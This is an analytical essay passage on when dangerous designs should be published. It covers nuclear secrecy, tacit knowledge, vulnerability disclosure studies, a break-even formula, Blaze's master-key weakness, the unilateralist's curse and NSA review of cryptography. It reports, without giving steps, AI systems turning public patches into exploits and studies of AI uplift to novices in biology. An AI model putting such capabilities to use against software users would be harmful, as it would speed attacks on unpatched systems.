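His letter may not have made much difference. A spy had sent Moscow the British report on the feasibility of a bomb in the autumn of 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after news of German work had also arrived, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Flyorov's inference is still a problem for anyone who wants a whole field to withhold its work. Readers may well notice when every author on a subject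 stops publishing at once, though they seldom notice when one author withholds a paper. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but these evidently did not hide the gap.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s the physics was much better known, and American officials wanted to know how much the next state to build a bomb (the "Nth country") could do with public information alone. The laboratory at Livermore, California, hired young physicists to find out. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967 and names three participants, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden. All had recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics.

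The participants in the Nth Country Experiment could use only unclassified sources. To test an idea, they described an experiment on paper, and experienced staff worked out the result and sent it back. Selden replaced Pipkorn partway through. One participant called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project", in a document released by the National Security Archive. The final verdict was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The public version of the official account, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, edited by Frank (1967), is heavily redacted. However, *Nth Country Experiment* on Kris Yotam's wiki records that Frank told Dobson and Selden their design was comparable to the Hiroshima bomb.

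The result supports the claim that a capable state would get a basic design anyway. If a pair of good physicists needs just under three years, *r* for such a pair is roughly a third, although one success is not enough to establish a rate. The experiment is weaker evidence about other users and other designs. The participants knew that a bomb would work, and they could read two decades of literature that had not existed in 1940. The staff's answers also gave them feedback that a real programme would have needed laboratories and tests to get. They did not have to obtain the nuclear material or make any parts. A terrorist group, with neither physicists nor an industry, would have been in a very different position.

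### Skill that is hard to write down

Many people who think publication is fairly harmless argue that having a design is still far from having a weapon. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, attribute part of this gap to tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which can go into documents and files, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. People acquire tacit knowledge, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult metal, by practice, usually beside someone who already has it.

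In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They suggest that if all the designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted to build it again would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old drawings.

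The Soviet project partly supports them. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Khariton and Igor Kurchatov, who directed the work, decided to copy it. Kurchatov promised a bomb for 1947, but the test came in August 1949, after the first production reactor had been shut for a year. The project did not produce usable enriched uranium until 1951. Even with a working design to copy and hundreds of thousands of workers, the Soviet Union took about as long as the Manhattan Project had.

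The Soviet Union faced obstacles besides a lack of tacit knowledge. In 1945 it did not know where to find enough uranium, the war had wrecked much of its industry, and Khariton's team rechecked everything because they could not fully trust Fuchs's information. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a would-be nuclear state needs besides the will, and most of the list is materials, plants, specialists and money. The United States provides a cleaner example of tacit knowledge as an obstacle. In the 2000s it tried to make more of a warhead material it had invented, code-named Fogbank, but found that it had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experienced staff had gone. Making the material again took years of effort.

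If a design's readers lack the skill to use it, publishing it is safe only until they acquire that skill, and nobody can recall the design then. They might hire an expert, or buy equipment that does the delicate work for them.

AI might also supply the skill, since a beginner can ask a chatbot what went wrong at each step. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners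 solved biological problems at a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

These results suggest that AI was giving beginners expert knowledge but not yet practical skill. But the laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. An author who relies on readers' lack of skill today should consider whether they will still lack it in later years, while the design remains available.

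### "Someone else will publish it soon"

Joliot's team published partly because they expected others to do so. Many authors reason the same way. If another laboratory will publish the result next month, an author who withholds it loses the credit and protects the public for only a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not base the decision on whether the likely users would get the design anyway. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each would prefer that nobody published it. If each expects another to publish, all five will publish, and their predictions will come true only because they acted on them. Something close to this happened in 1939, when researchers at Columbia were ready to wait but those in Paris did not believe anyone would. Shevlane and Dafoe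 apply the same reasoning to the claim that one more paper adds little to what is already in print, since small contributions can add up to a complete design.

Their reply fails when the others will not follow the rule. Szilard wanted Columbia to keep withholding its papers. Columbia could read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read Columbia's, and Szilard argued that this disadvantage would eventually persuade Joliot to join. This might have worked with more time, but after Joliot's last cable, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released the papers. A laboratory that keeps a rule alone gives up credit, and possibly funding, for a delay that its rivals can end at any time. It has good reason to do so only if its example may persuade others or if even a short delay is valuable, for instance because someone is finishing a vaccine.

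The reply also does not help against attackers who can make the discovery themselves or who already know it. If Tomlinson's burglars knew how to pick a lock, an agreement among locksmiths would not have kept that knowledge from them. A rule cannot protect a design already in print, although an author who gathers scattered facts into one clear account, as Morland did, may still save a reader a good deal of work.

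The American physicists of 1940 had unusual advantages that helped their rule on withholding papers hold. Few laboratories could do the research, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Dated manuscripts protected the authors' claims to priority, and Szilard had proposed extra pay for young physicists whose careers still depended on publishing. German troops were also overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Researchers today can post a paper online without an editor's approval, so a similar rule would need the support of their employers and funders.

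## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

A published design reaches defenders as well as attackers, and the defenders may already have it. If a software company knows about a flaw and is repairing it, an article describing the flaw mostly helps thieves. If the company doesn't know about the flaw, the article may prompt it to make the repair. Shevlane and Dafoe call the question of which side publication helps more the offence-defence balance. They took the term from scholars of international relations, who use it to compare how easy attack and defence are, for instance once armies have machine guns.

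### What each side can do with the design

Attackers gain from a publication only if they notice it, understand it and can get whatever else the attack requires. They can sometimes use knowledge meant for defence. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When they filtered Grover's articles through the detector, the articles that got past it were harder to detect. A propagandist with the detector could do the same, so Shevlane and Dafoe see a case for not making detectors freely available.

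Knowledge meant for attack may be useless for defence. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, although the builder does need to know how large an explosion the bunker must withstand. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own.

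How much defenders gain depends on how many more people would start work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be put into use. Software does well on all three, since patches are often quick to write and computers can install them automatically. In other fields, solutions are harder to find or use. HIV still had no vaccine in 2020, nearly forty years after doctors first described AIDS. A drone can approach an oil plant from any direction, so the plant's owners cannot simply block its path. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising others by voice. For this last reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expect that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

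### First attacks and repeated attacks

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why computer experts and soldiers disagree so completely about secrecy. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while a wartime slogan was "loose lips sink ships". Swire argued that each side is right under certain conditions, and he sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from his paper.

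| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: the design of a cipher |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: the mutations that would let a bird virus spread |

Managed access belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, where both sides badly want the information.

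Swire thought secrecy works best against a first attack. A covered pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who survives or watches will walk round it next time. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a copy of a popular program thousands of times and learn something from each attempt, so hiding its design protects it poorly. They have few chances to probe a military base. Its commander also knows who the defenders are and can order them to act, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a popular program cannot privately reach everybody who uses it.

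On a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected that Swire had missed a basic difference between digital and physical security. He asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" People notice when a chair is stolen but may not notice when a file is copied. This strengthens the case for publishing software flaws, since defenders cannot count on learning about a secret flaw from attacks that exploit it.

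*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that Swire ranked his factors only as high or low. That is enough to decide whether to disclose a minefield or a cipher, but it does not settle cases where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot.

### Governments that know about a weakness

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They separated general information, which people can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information about weaknesses the government already knows.

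In one model, the government and terrorists race to find weaknesses in a limited set of targets, and releasing general information speeds up both searches. The longer the terrorists look for a better target, the more weaknesses the government has time to repair, so at some point the terrorists should stop searching and attack the best target they have found. If the government's side searches much faster than the terrorists, a release can reduce the expected damage even though it also helps the terrorists.

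For example, an American border programme used fingerprints to keep out known terrorists, and a government institute had published data on how well fingerprint readers performed. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used the data to show that terrorists could evade the system by making their prints hard to read. They also found a remedy, which was to scan more fingers of anyone whose prints were poor. The programme's managers had never thought of the problem, so they would not have known which expert to consult in private.

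Publishing a known weakness makes terrorists more likely to find the target, but may also make the target harder to attack. Shapiro and Siegel favour release when terrorists probably know about the weakness already and openness would greatly improve the defence. Anyone could see tank cars of dangerous chemicals passing close to the US Capitol, so discussing them revealed little. But if airport swabs missed a certain explosive, terrorists would need considerable research to find out, so the government should keep quiet.

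Publicity can also persuade reluctant owners to pay for protection. Some large transformers in the American power grid take months to replace, yet electricity companies kept no spares because the transformers rarely failed in normal use. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the industry began to stockpile spares seriously only after many articles had described the danger.

Their optimism depends on the public having many more good analysts than the terrorists have. In 2010 they thought this was nearly always true. It probably still is, but a small group can now use a capable AI model to do some of the work it lacks analysts for. Their examples also involve weaknesses that can be fixed, and publishing a weapon design may not reveal any weakness of that kind.

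### A break-even test

A rough test can combine these factors. None of these scholars proposed it, and it simplifies a great deal, but it shows which estimates matter most. It uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *c* is the chance that attackers get the design even if the author withholds it.
- *k* is the chance that defenders get it even if the author withholds it.
- *f* is the share of the harm that a fix prevents once defenders know.

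Suppose attackers who had the design would do harm *H* if nobody defended against it. If the author publishes, both attackers and defenders have the design. The fix prevents a share *f* of the harm, so (1 − *f*)*H* remains.

If the author withholds the design, there is no harm unless the attackers get it anyway, which has a chance of *c*. In that case the defenders may also know, with a chance of *k*, and so on average they prevent a share *kf*. The expected harm is *c*(1 − *kf*)*H*. As *H* appears on both sides it cancels out, and publication lowers the expected harm when

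1 − *f* < *c*(1 − *kf*).

The size of the possible disaster therefore does not affect which choice is better, only how much depends on choosing correctly.

Most of the factors that Shevlane and Dafoe list for defenders go into *f*. For a software flaw, suppose there is a 95% chance that someone writes a patch in time, that the patch stops the attack completely, and that it reaches 90% of the vulnerable computers. Then *f* is 0.95 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.855. For a pathogen, suppose there is a 30% chance of a vaccine in time, that it prevents half the deaths among those who receive it, and that it reaches 40% of people. Then *f* is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.06. All the numbers in the table are invented.

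| | Software flaw | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, attackers get it anyway | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *k*, defenders get it anyway | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *f*, harm a fix prevents | 0.855 | 0.06 |
| Harm if published, as a share of *H* | 0.145 | 0.94 |
| Harm if withheld, as a share of *H* | 0.66 | 0.097 |
| Value of *f* at which the two are equal | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Better choice | Publish | Withhold |

The break-even value of *f* is (1 − *c*)/(1 − *ck*). In the software case, publication would be justified even if a patch prevented only a quarter of the harm. Publishing the pathogen's details would be justified only if the defence were nearly perfect. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has likewise argued that attack is easier than defence in biology.

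If no fix exists, *f* is zero and publication cannot improve security, however likely the attackers are to have the design. Publication also cannot help if the defenders are certain to have the design already.

### What the test leaves out

Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the test covers only security. Openness also benefits science and the public. Those benefits could justify publishing a design that narrowly fails the test, but it is hard to see how they could outweigh the likely deaths in the pathogen example.

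The test also treats the attackers as one group, so *c* must represent all the likely users, not just the most capable. *k* should be the chance that defenders know when attackers do, which may be high if victims notice attacks and low if, as Aitel feared, they don't.

The biggest omission is an option between publishing and silence, in which the finder of a software flaw tells only the company that makes the program. If that led to an equally good repair, the expected harm would be *c*(1 − *f*), or 0.116 in the software example, which is lower than the 0.145 for publication. But a company under no public pressure may delay the repair, and users who haven't heard about the flaw may not install the patch. If private notice reduced *f* from 0.855 to below about 0.82, publication would again be better. Because the margin is so narrow, the argument about software flaws depends largely on whether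 secrecy slows repairs and how many attacks publicity adds.

### Measuring the effects of disclosure

Disclosing a software vulnerability seems to make companies patch it sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

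Two of the same researchers also studied attackers. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate visitors, which made attacks easy to identify. They followed 328 software flaws over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Publishing a flaw rather than keeping it secret added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48.

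Patches also helped attackers start sooner. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days after when a patch was released at the same time. Anyone can compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed, so releasing a patch partly discloses the flaw.

These figures are uncertain because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. In another calculation, the team put the effect of publishing at 0.11 attacks a day, not 0.74, and found that patching a public flaw added 0.17 attacks a day instead of reducing them. When the team allowed for the time since publication and patching, patching a public flaw again reduced attacks. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular company, which may be the most damaging kind.

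Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used much more data in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They compared flaws that finders announced to everyone at once with flaws that finders first reported to the software's maker or a security company. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more targets, especially when many other flaws were being disclosed. The attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. In the LSE Business Review, the two wrote that their data covered 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, and that attackers probably gave up earlier because firms had put defences in place earlier.

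The same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage. Early attacks hit more unprotected computers, so full disclosure may do more total harm even though the attacks stop sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra did not conclude that limited disclosure was better.

Publishing a ready-made attack before a patch exists looks worse. Kenna Security, which sells software for managing flaws, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers exploited in 2019. They found that such a release gave attackers a 47-day head start over defenders, according to SC Magazine. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* gives another possible explanation, which is that published code makes attacks easier to detect, so some of them may have gone unnoticed until the code came out.

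These findings support a compromise that the industry already uses. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, usually 90 days. The deadline keeps pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, which secrecy would remove, and most users can get a patch before most attackers learn the details.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

AI could upset that compromise by making both attacks and repairs faster. *FORGE* (2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 agents exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given their descriptions. A later system, CVE-GENIE, reproduced 51% of 841 published flaws for $2.77 each. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write attacks on web browsers within hours. GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information public on the day of each release.

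*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared such demonstrations with more than 300,000 public records of software flaws. The number of new records from January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026, but attacks did not come noticeably faster. Among flaws that the American cybersecurity agency listed as exploited within 90 days of their first record, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public attack code took a median of five days to appear in 2026, compared with one or two in the previous six years.

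The security firm Mandiant found a much sharper change in the average time from a patch to the first known attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. The negative number means that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch. But most of the fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues cannot tell whether defenders have so far kept up or attackers are not yet using these systems on a large scale.

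Repairs have not become generally faster either. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software makers, gives them 120 days to fix each one. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median repair time was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. AI can write good patches, though. Only 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's system for its partners had to be withdrawn, and Google's Chrome team repaired flaws credited to AI in 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general.

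Checking and installing repairs is often the bottleneck. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 flaws that Anthropic reported after review by an outside firm, and 5% of the 3,216 it sent directly. Google's Project Zero had 93% of its reported flaws fixed in an earlier period, but its researchers sent far fewer reports and chose them carefully. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in other ways, including the age and severity of the flaws. Organisations may also leave finished patches uninstalled. Verizon reports that they had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

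These changes give an author reasons both to withhold and to publish. If attackers can use AI to turn a published flaw into an attack within hours, fewer users will have installed the patch in time, so *f* falls and publication becomes more dangerous. But AI also helps attackers find unpublished flaws, which raises *c* and makes silence less useful. One older estimate was that others rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of silence had ended. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any flaw they find with AI as already public.

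If that is becoming normal, the best response is usually to shorten the period of silence and get patches onto users' machines faster. Publishing before a patch exists would still make sense if users could protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the affected feature.

### Master keys

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of codebreaking to door locks. Many offices, schools and blocks of flats have a separate key for each door and a master key that opens them all. Blaze found that someone with the key to one door could make the master key with little skill and cheap materials (*Cryptology and Physical Security*, October 2002). He quietly sent the details to locksmiths and the police, and the *New York Times* reported the discovery in January 2003.

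In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, a fact sheet he issued that month, Blaze (2003) wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Owners could buy resistant locks, but few shops sold them, and every door would need one. They could also split a building into several smaller master-key systems, which would limit the damage from a copied key but not prevent it. Blaze published because there was evidence that the method was already circulating among criminals, and he thought a warning would now do more good than harm.

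Angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) dismissed these complaints as contradictory. They could both be true, because every locksmith may know something that hardly any tenant does. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, confirmed that the trade taught such techniques and said they were more than a century old.

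Blaze's better argument concerns the customers. He had heard that the industry had known of the weakness for over fifty years without warning them. Resistant designs existed, but they disappeared because buyers saw no reason to choose them. Two people on a cryptography mailing list were less convinced. Sassaman (2003) explained that the trade doubted whether customers could judge their own risks, and did not want to push expensive locks on people who did not need them. Cohen (2003) asked whether Blaze knew what better locks cost to make, or how burglars usually got in.

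Suppose that publication led owners to prevent 10% of the harm, and that there was a 10% chance they would have learned of the weakness anyway. Under the break-even test, Blaze should have published only if there was more than about a 91% chance that the likely users already had the method. The chance may have been that high for professional burglars, but it was probably lower for a resentful employee with an office key, the sort of person who could use the method but would never have thought of it. Publication may prevent more than 10% of the harm over several decades, since people who choose locks for new buildings can avoid the weakness at little extra cost.

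Blaze was right to warn lock owners, but publishing the method is harder to defend. Owners could follow the advice in his fact sheet without knowing how to copy a master key. Some locksmiths insisted that the method could not work, so people might not have believed a warning that left it out. But a security firm was already offering a video of the method to qualified professionals, who could have vouched for him. Withholding the method would probably have delayed attackers only modestly, because people had been posting instructions for making master keys on the internet for up to fifteen years.

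## Who should decide, and can the stated motive be believed?

Locksmiths had known for generations how to copy a master key, and most of them kept the method within the trade. Blaze published it without their agreement. Only one person had to favor publication for the method to become public, however many locksmiths thought it was a mistake.

### When any holder can publish

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why decisions tend to go wrong when each holder of a dangerous design can decide alone whether to publish it. Suppose several people hold the same design, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates how much good or harm publication would do, with some error. If they act separately, anyone who thinks publication would do good will publish the design, so the most optimistic holder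 decides for all. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize's value.

If publication would in fact do harm, and each of *N* holders has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that none of them publishes is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one does is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten people hold the design and each independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is true even if none of them is careless or selfish.

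The formula overestimates the risk when people think alike. Colleagues who rely on the same risk assessment will often make the same mistake, and if all ten always erred together, the chance of release would still be 10%. The formula is more accurate for strangers, such as researchers in different countries who find the same flaw.

The curse also works in reverse when every holder has a veto, because one refusal can block what all the others support. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Companies that share a software flaw are in a similar position if they have agreed to warn users only when all of them consent.

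The table shows the same reasoning applied to ten holders under four rules. The middle column covers the case where publication would do harm and each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. The last column covers the case where publication would do good and each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful design | Chance of blocking a useful disclosure |
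|---|---|---|
| Any one holder may publish | 65% | Almost nil |
| Two must agree | 26% | Almost nil |
| Six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | Almost nil | 65% |

Requiring even one other holder to agree cuts the risk of a harmful release by more than half. A majority vote nearly removes that risk, though it would block a useful disclosure about once in 600 cases. For a very dangerous design, the holders might reasonably require more than a majority, since nobody can undo a publication.

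Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. First, the holders can share their evidence and try to agree. Second, if they cannot talk, each can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour of publishing. In the paper's model, where estimates have a typical error of 1, two holders should each publish only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54, and four only if they estimate it at more than 1. Third, the holders can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, through an existing law, a vote, or a guess at how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference the next year could agree on safety rules.

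When holders share a dangerous design as evidence, everyone they consult becomes another person who could publish it. If each person has a 10% chance of misjudging the design and releasing it alone, expanding the group from ten people to fifteen raises the risk of release from 65% to 79%. The holders should therefore agree on a rule for deciding before they consult anyone, or describe what the design does without showing how it works.

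The usual objection to deferring to peers is that many people who defied theirs turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought he should not. They reply that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in answer to them, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a principle of conformity would add to it. It still makes an exception for sharing weapons technology. Ellsberg's case also differs from publishing a weapon design because he leaked a record of what officials had done.

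A better objection is that real holders often have different aims. Bostrom and colleagues count *The Progressive*'s article as an example of the curse, because the governments that had the hydrogen bomb had each decided to keep its mechanism secret. But those governments were protecting a military advantage. Their silence gave Morland very little evidence about whether publication would harm the public, just as locksmiths' silence gave Blaze little evidence about the interests of their customers. An author should give weight to other holders' restraint only to the extent that those holders seem to be weighing the same harms.

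### The National Security Agency as judge

A state seems well placed to decide whether a dangerous design should be published, since it can bind everyone within its borders who has the design and may know of dangers that the designer cannot see. American cryptographers dealt with their government in this role between 1975 and 1982. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign messages and protects American ones, and until then it had been almost alone in studying cryptography.

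*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, from paying for any work on codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes only a researcher's inquiry about whether the NSA had the sole right to fund such work. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such a right.

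The next year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two had worked without secret material, according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. To avoid trouble, Hellman had asked the agency's staff which topics he should leave alone, but they would not tell him.

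In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, giving only his home address. He warned that articles and talks on cryptography might violate arms export law. Journalists found he worked for the NSA. Its new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but warned him that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you." That October Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his students, who stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action.

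George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent on it. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. If he explained its principles to anyone except federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reasons, no time limit and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government withdrew both orders in 1978. That May the Justice Department had also advised that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop scientists from disclosing their own ideas about codes.

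Inman drew the opposite lesson from these defeats. In a speech quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, he answered people who thought the government had too much power over private work on codes: "my concern is that the government has too little." When he failed to get a new law, he turned to a voluntary scheme. A study group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's lawyer, proposed that authors send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors would not have to take part or make the changes, and those who disagreed with the NSA could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser.

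Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against the scheme. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from practical designs, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. He did not object to showing the NSA his papers. On the television programme *Cryptography* (The MacNeil-Lehrer Report, 1982), he said the agency could simply join researchers' mailing lists. MIT already sent the agency papers this way, but MIT objected when a research grant required a formal review of up to 60 days.

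By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme and found a security problem in only two, which it settled with the authors. Pierce quotes a claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme, but that is hard to reconcile with 46 reviews in a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The small number of objections does not show that the scheme protected anything. Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's former lawyer, admitted on the same programme that it was often impossible to trace a paper's effect on codes.

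The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) judged that the scheme could work for codes but probably not for other subjects. Cryptographers could see the military importance of their results, there were few of them, and the NSA understood their work well enough not to object needlessly. For other university research, the National Academies recommended no restriction at all unless a technology met four tests:

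- It was moving quickly from basic science to use.
- It had direct military applications, or it was dual-use and involved production methods.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- No other source had it, except friendly countries with equally strict controls.

The panel proposed that when research met all four criteria but did not need to be classified, an agency could have 60 days to suggest changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to keep a count of the restrictions it imposed by contract. Without a count, nobody could tell how often those restrictions had been justified.

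Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was much smaller than he had feared, because foreign demand for good encryption grew slowly. The scheme lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as civilian uses multiplied. By 2014 Inman was worried about thefts from poorly protected American companies, and said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could get strong encryption into use. The NSA had also approved a grant application from Ronald Rivest of MIT that was too vague to alarm it. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, which came to secure most encrypted internet traffic. If the agency had understood the proposal, it would apparently have tried to stop it.

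### When the judge is also a likely user

These were partly forecasting mistakes, but the NSA also had an interest in the outcome. It read other people's messages, so a strong civilian cipher made its work harder. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key of a new standard cipher for banks and businesses from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the final version had 1/256 as many as originally planned. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false". He later explained that the aim had been a cipher that would keep out commercial rivals but not a determined state.

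A designer who distrusts the state has to consider what it would do with a paper submitted for review. The main risk with a cipher is that the state will suppress it, since a good cipher protects its users even from people who have read the design. But submitting a weapon design, or a way of breaking ciphers, gives it to a likely user. Wiener, who preferred to act as his own censor, could not have asked the armed forces whether it was safe for them to see his work without showing it to them.

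The decision could go to a reviewer who has no use for the design, such as a scientific academy or a panel drawn from several countries, but independent reviewers usually know less about the threat than the state does. The study group on cryptography worked without security clearances and felt unable to assess how much secrecy the NSA needed. A designer can learn some of what the state knows by describing the design's effect, withholding the method, and asking for reasons that an independent panel can check. This also carries legal risks, as the government sued *The Progressive*'s editors after they asked it only to check their facts.

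The state's advice is more credible when it goes against the state's own interest. If a spy agency recommends publishing a flaw it could have exploited, it is probably worried about the flaw. If it recommends secrecy instead, the reason could be the same worry or a wish to exploit the flaw.

### Companies with two reasons for silence

Companies have the same problem when secrecy protects both the public and their profits. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's abilities and many of its risks, but left out its size, its hardware, the training compute, the training method, and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these two reasons against the scientific value of openness.

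OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting the commercial reason, but the sentence does not show which reason applied to which detail. The model's size would have been much more useful to a rival laboratory than to someone writing spam. Hiding it can be defended on safety grounds, since details of a successful model may help competitors build dangerous ones sooner, but that argument applies to almost anything a company wants to keep from them.

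In 2026 the leading closed developers still publish long reports on the risks and test results of new models but say much less about how they made them. The law has begun to distinguish between what developers must tell the public and what they must tell regulators. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and most of them must also keep technical documentation that regulators can demand. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 lets the largest developers cut trade secrets and dangerous details from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can. If regulators enforce this requirement, companies will find it harder to give one vague explanation that covers both trade secrecy and safety.

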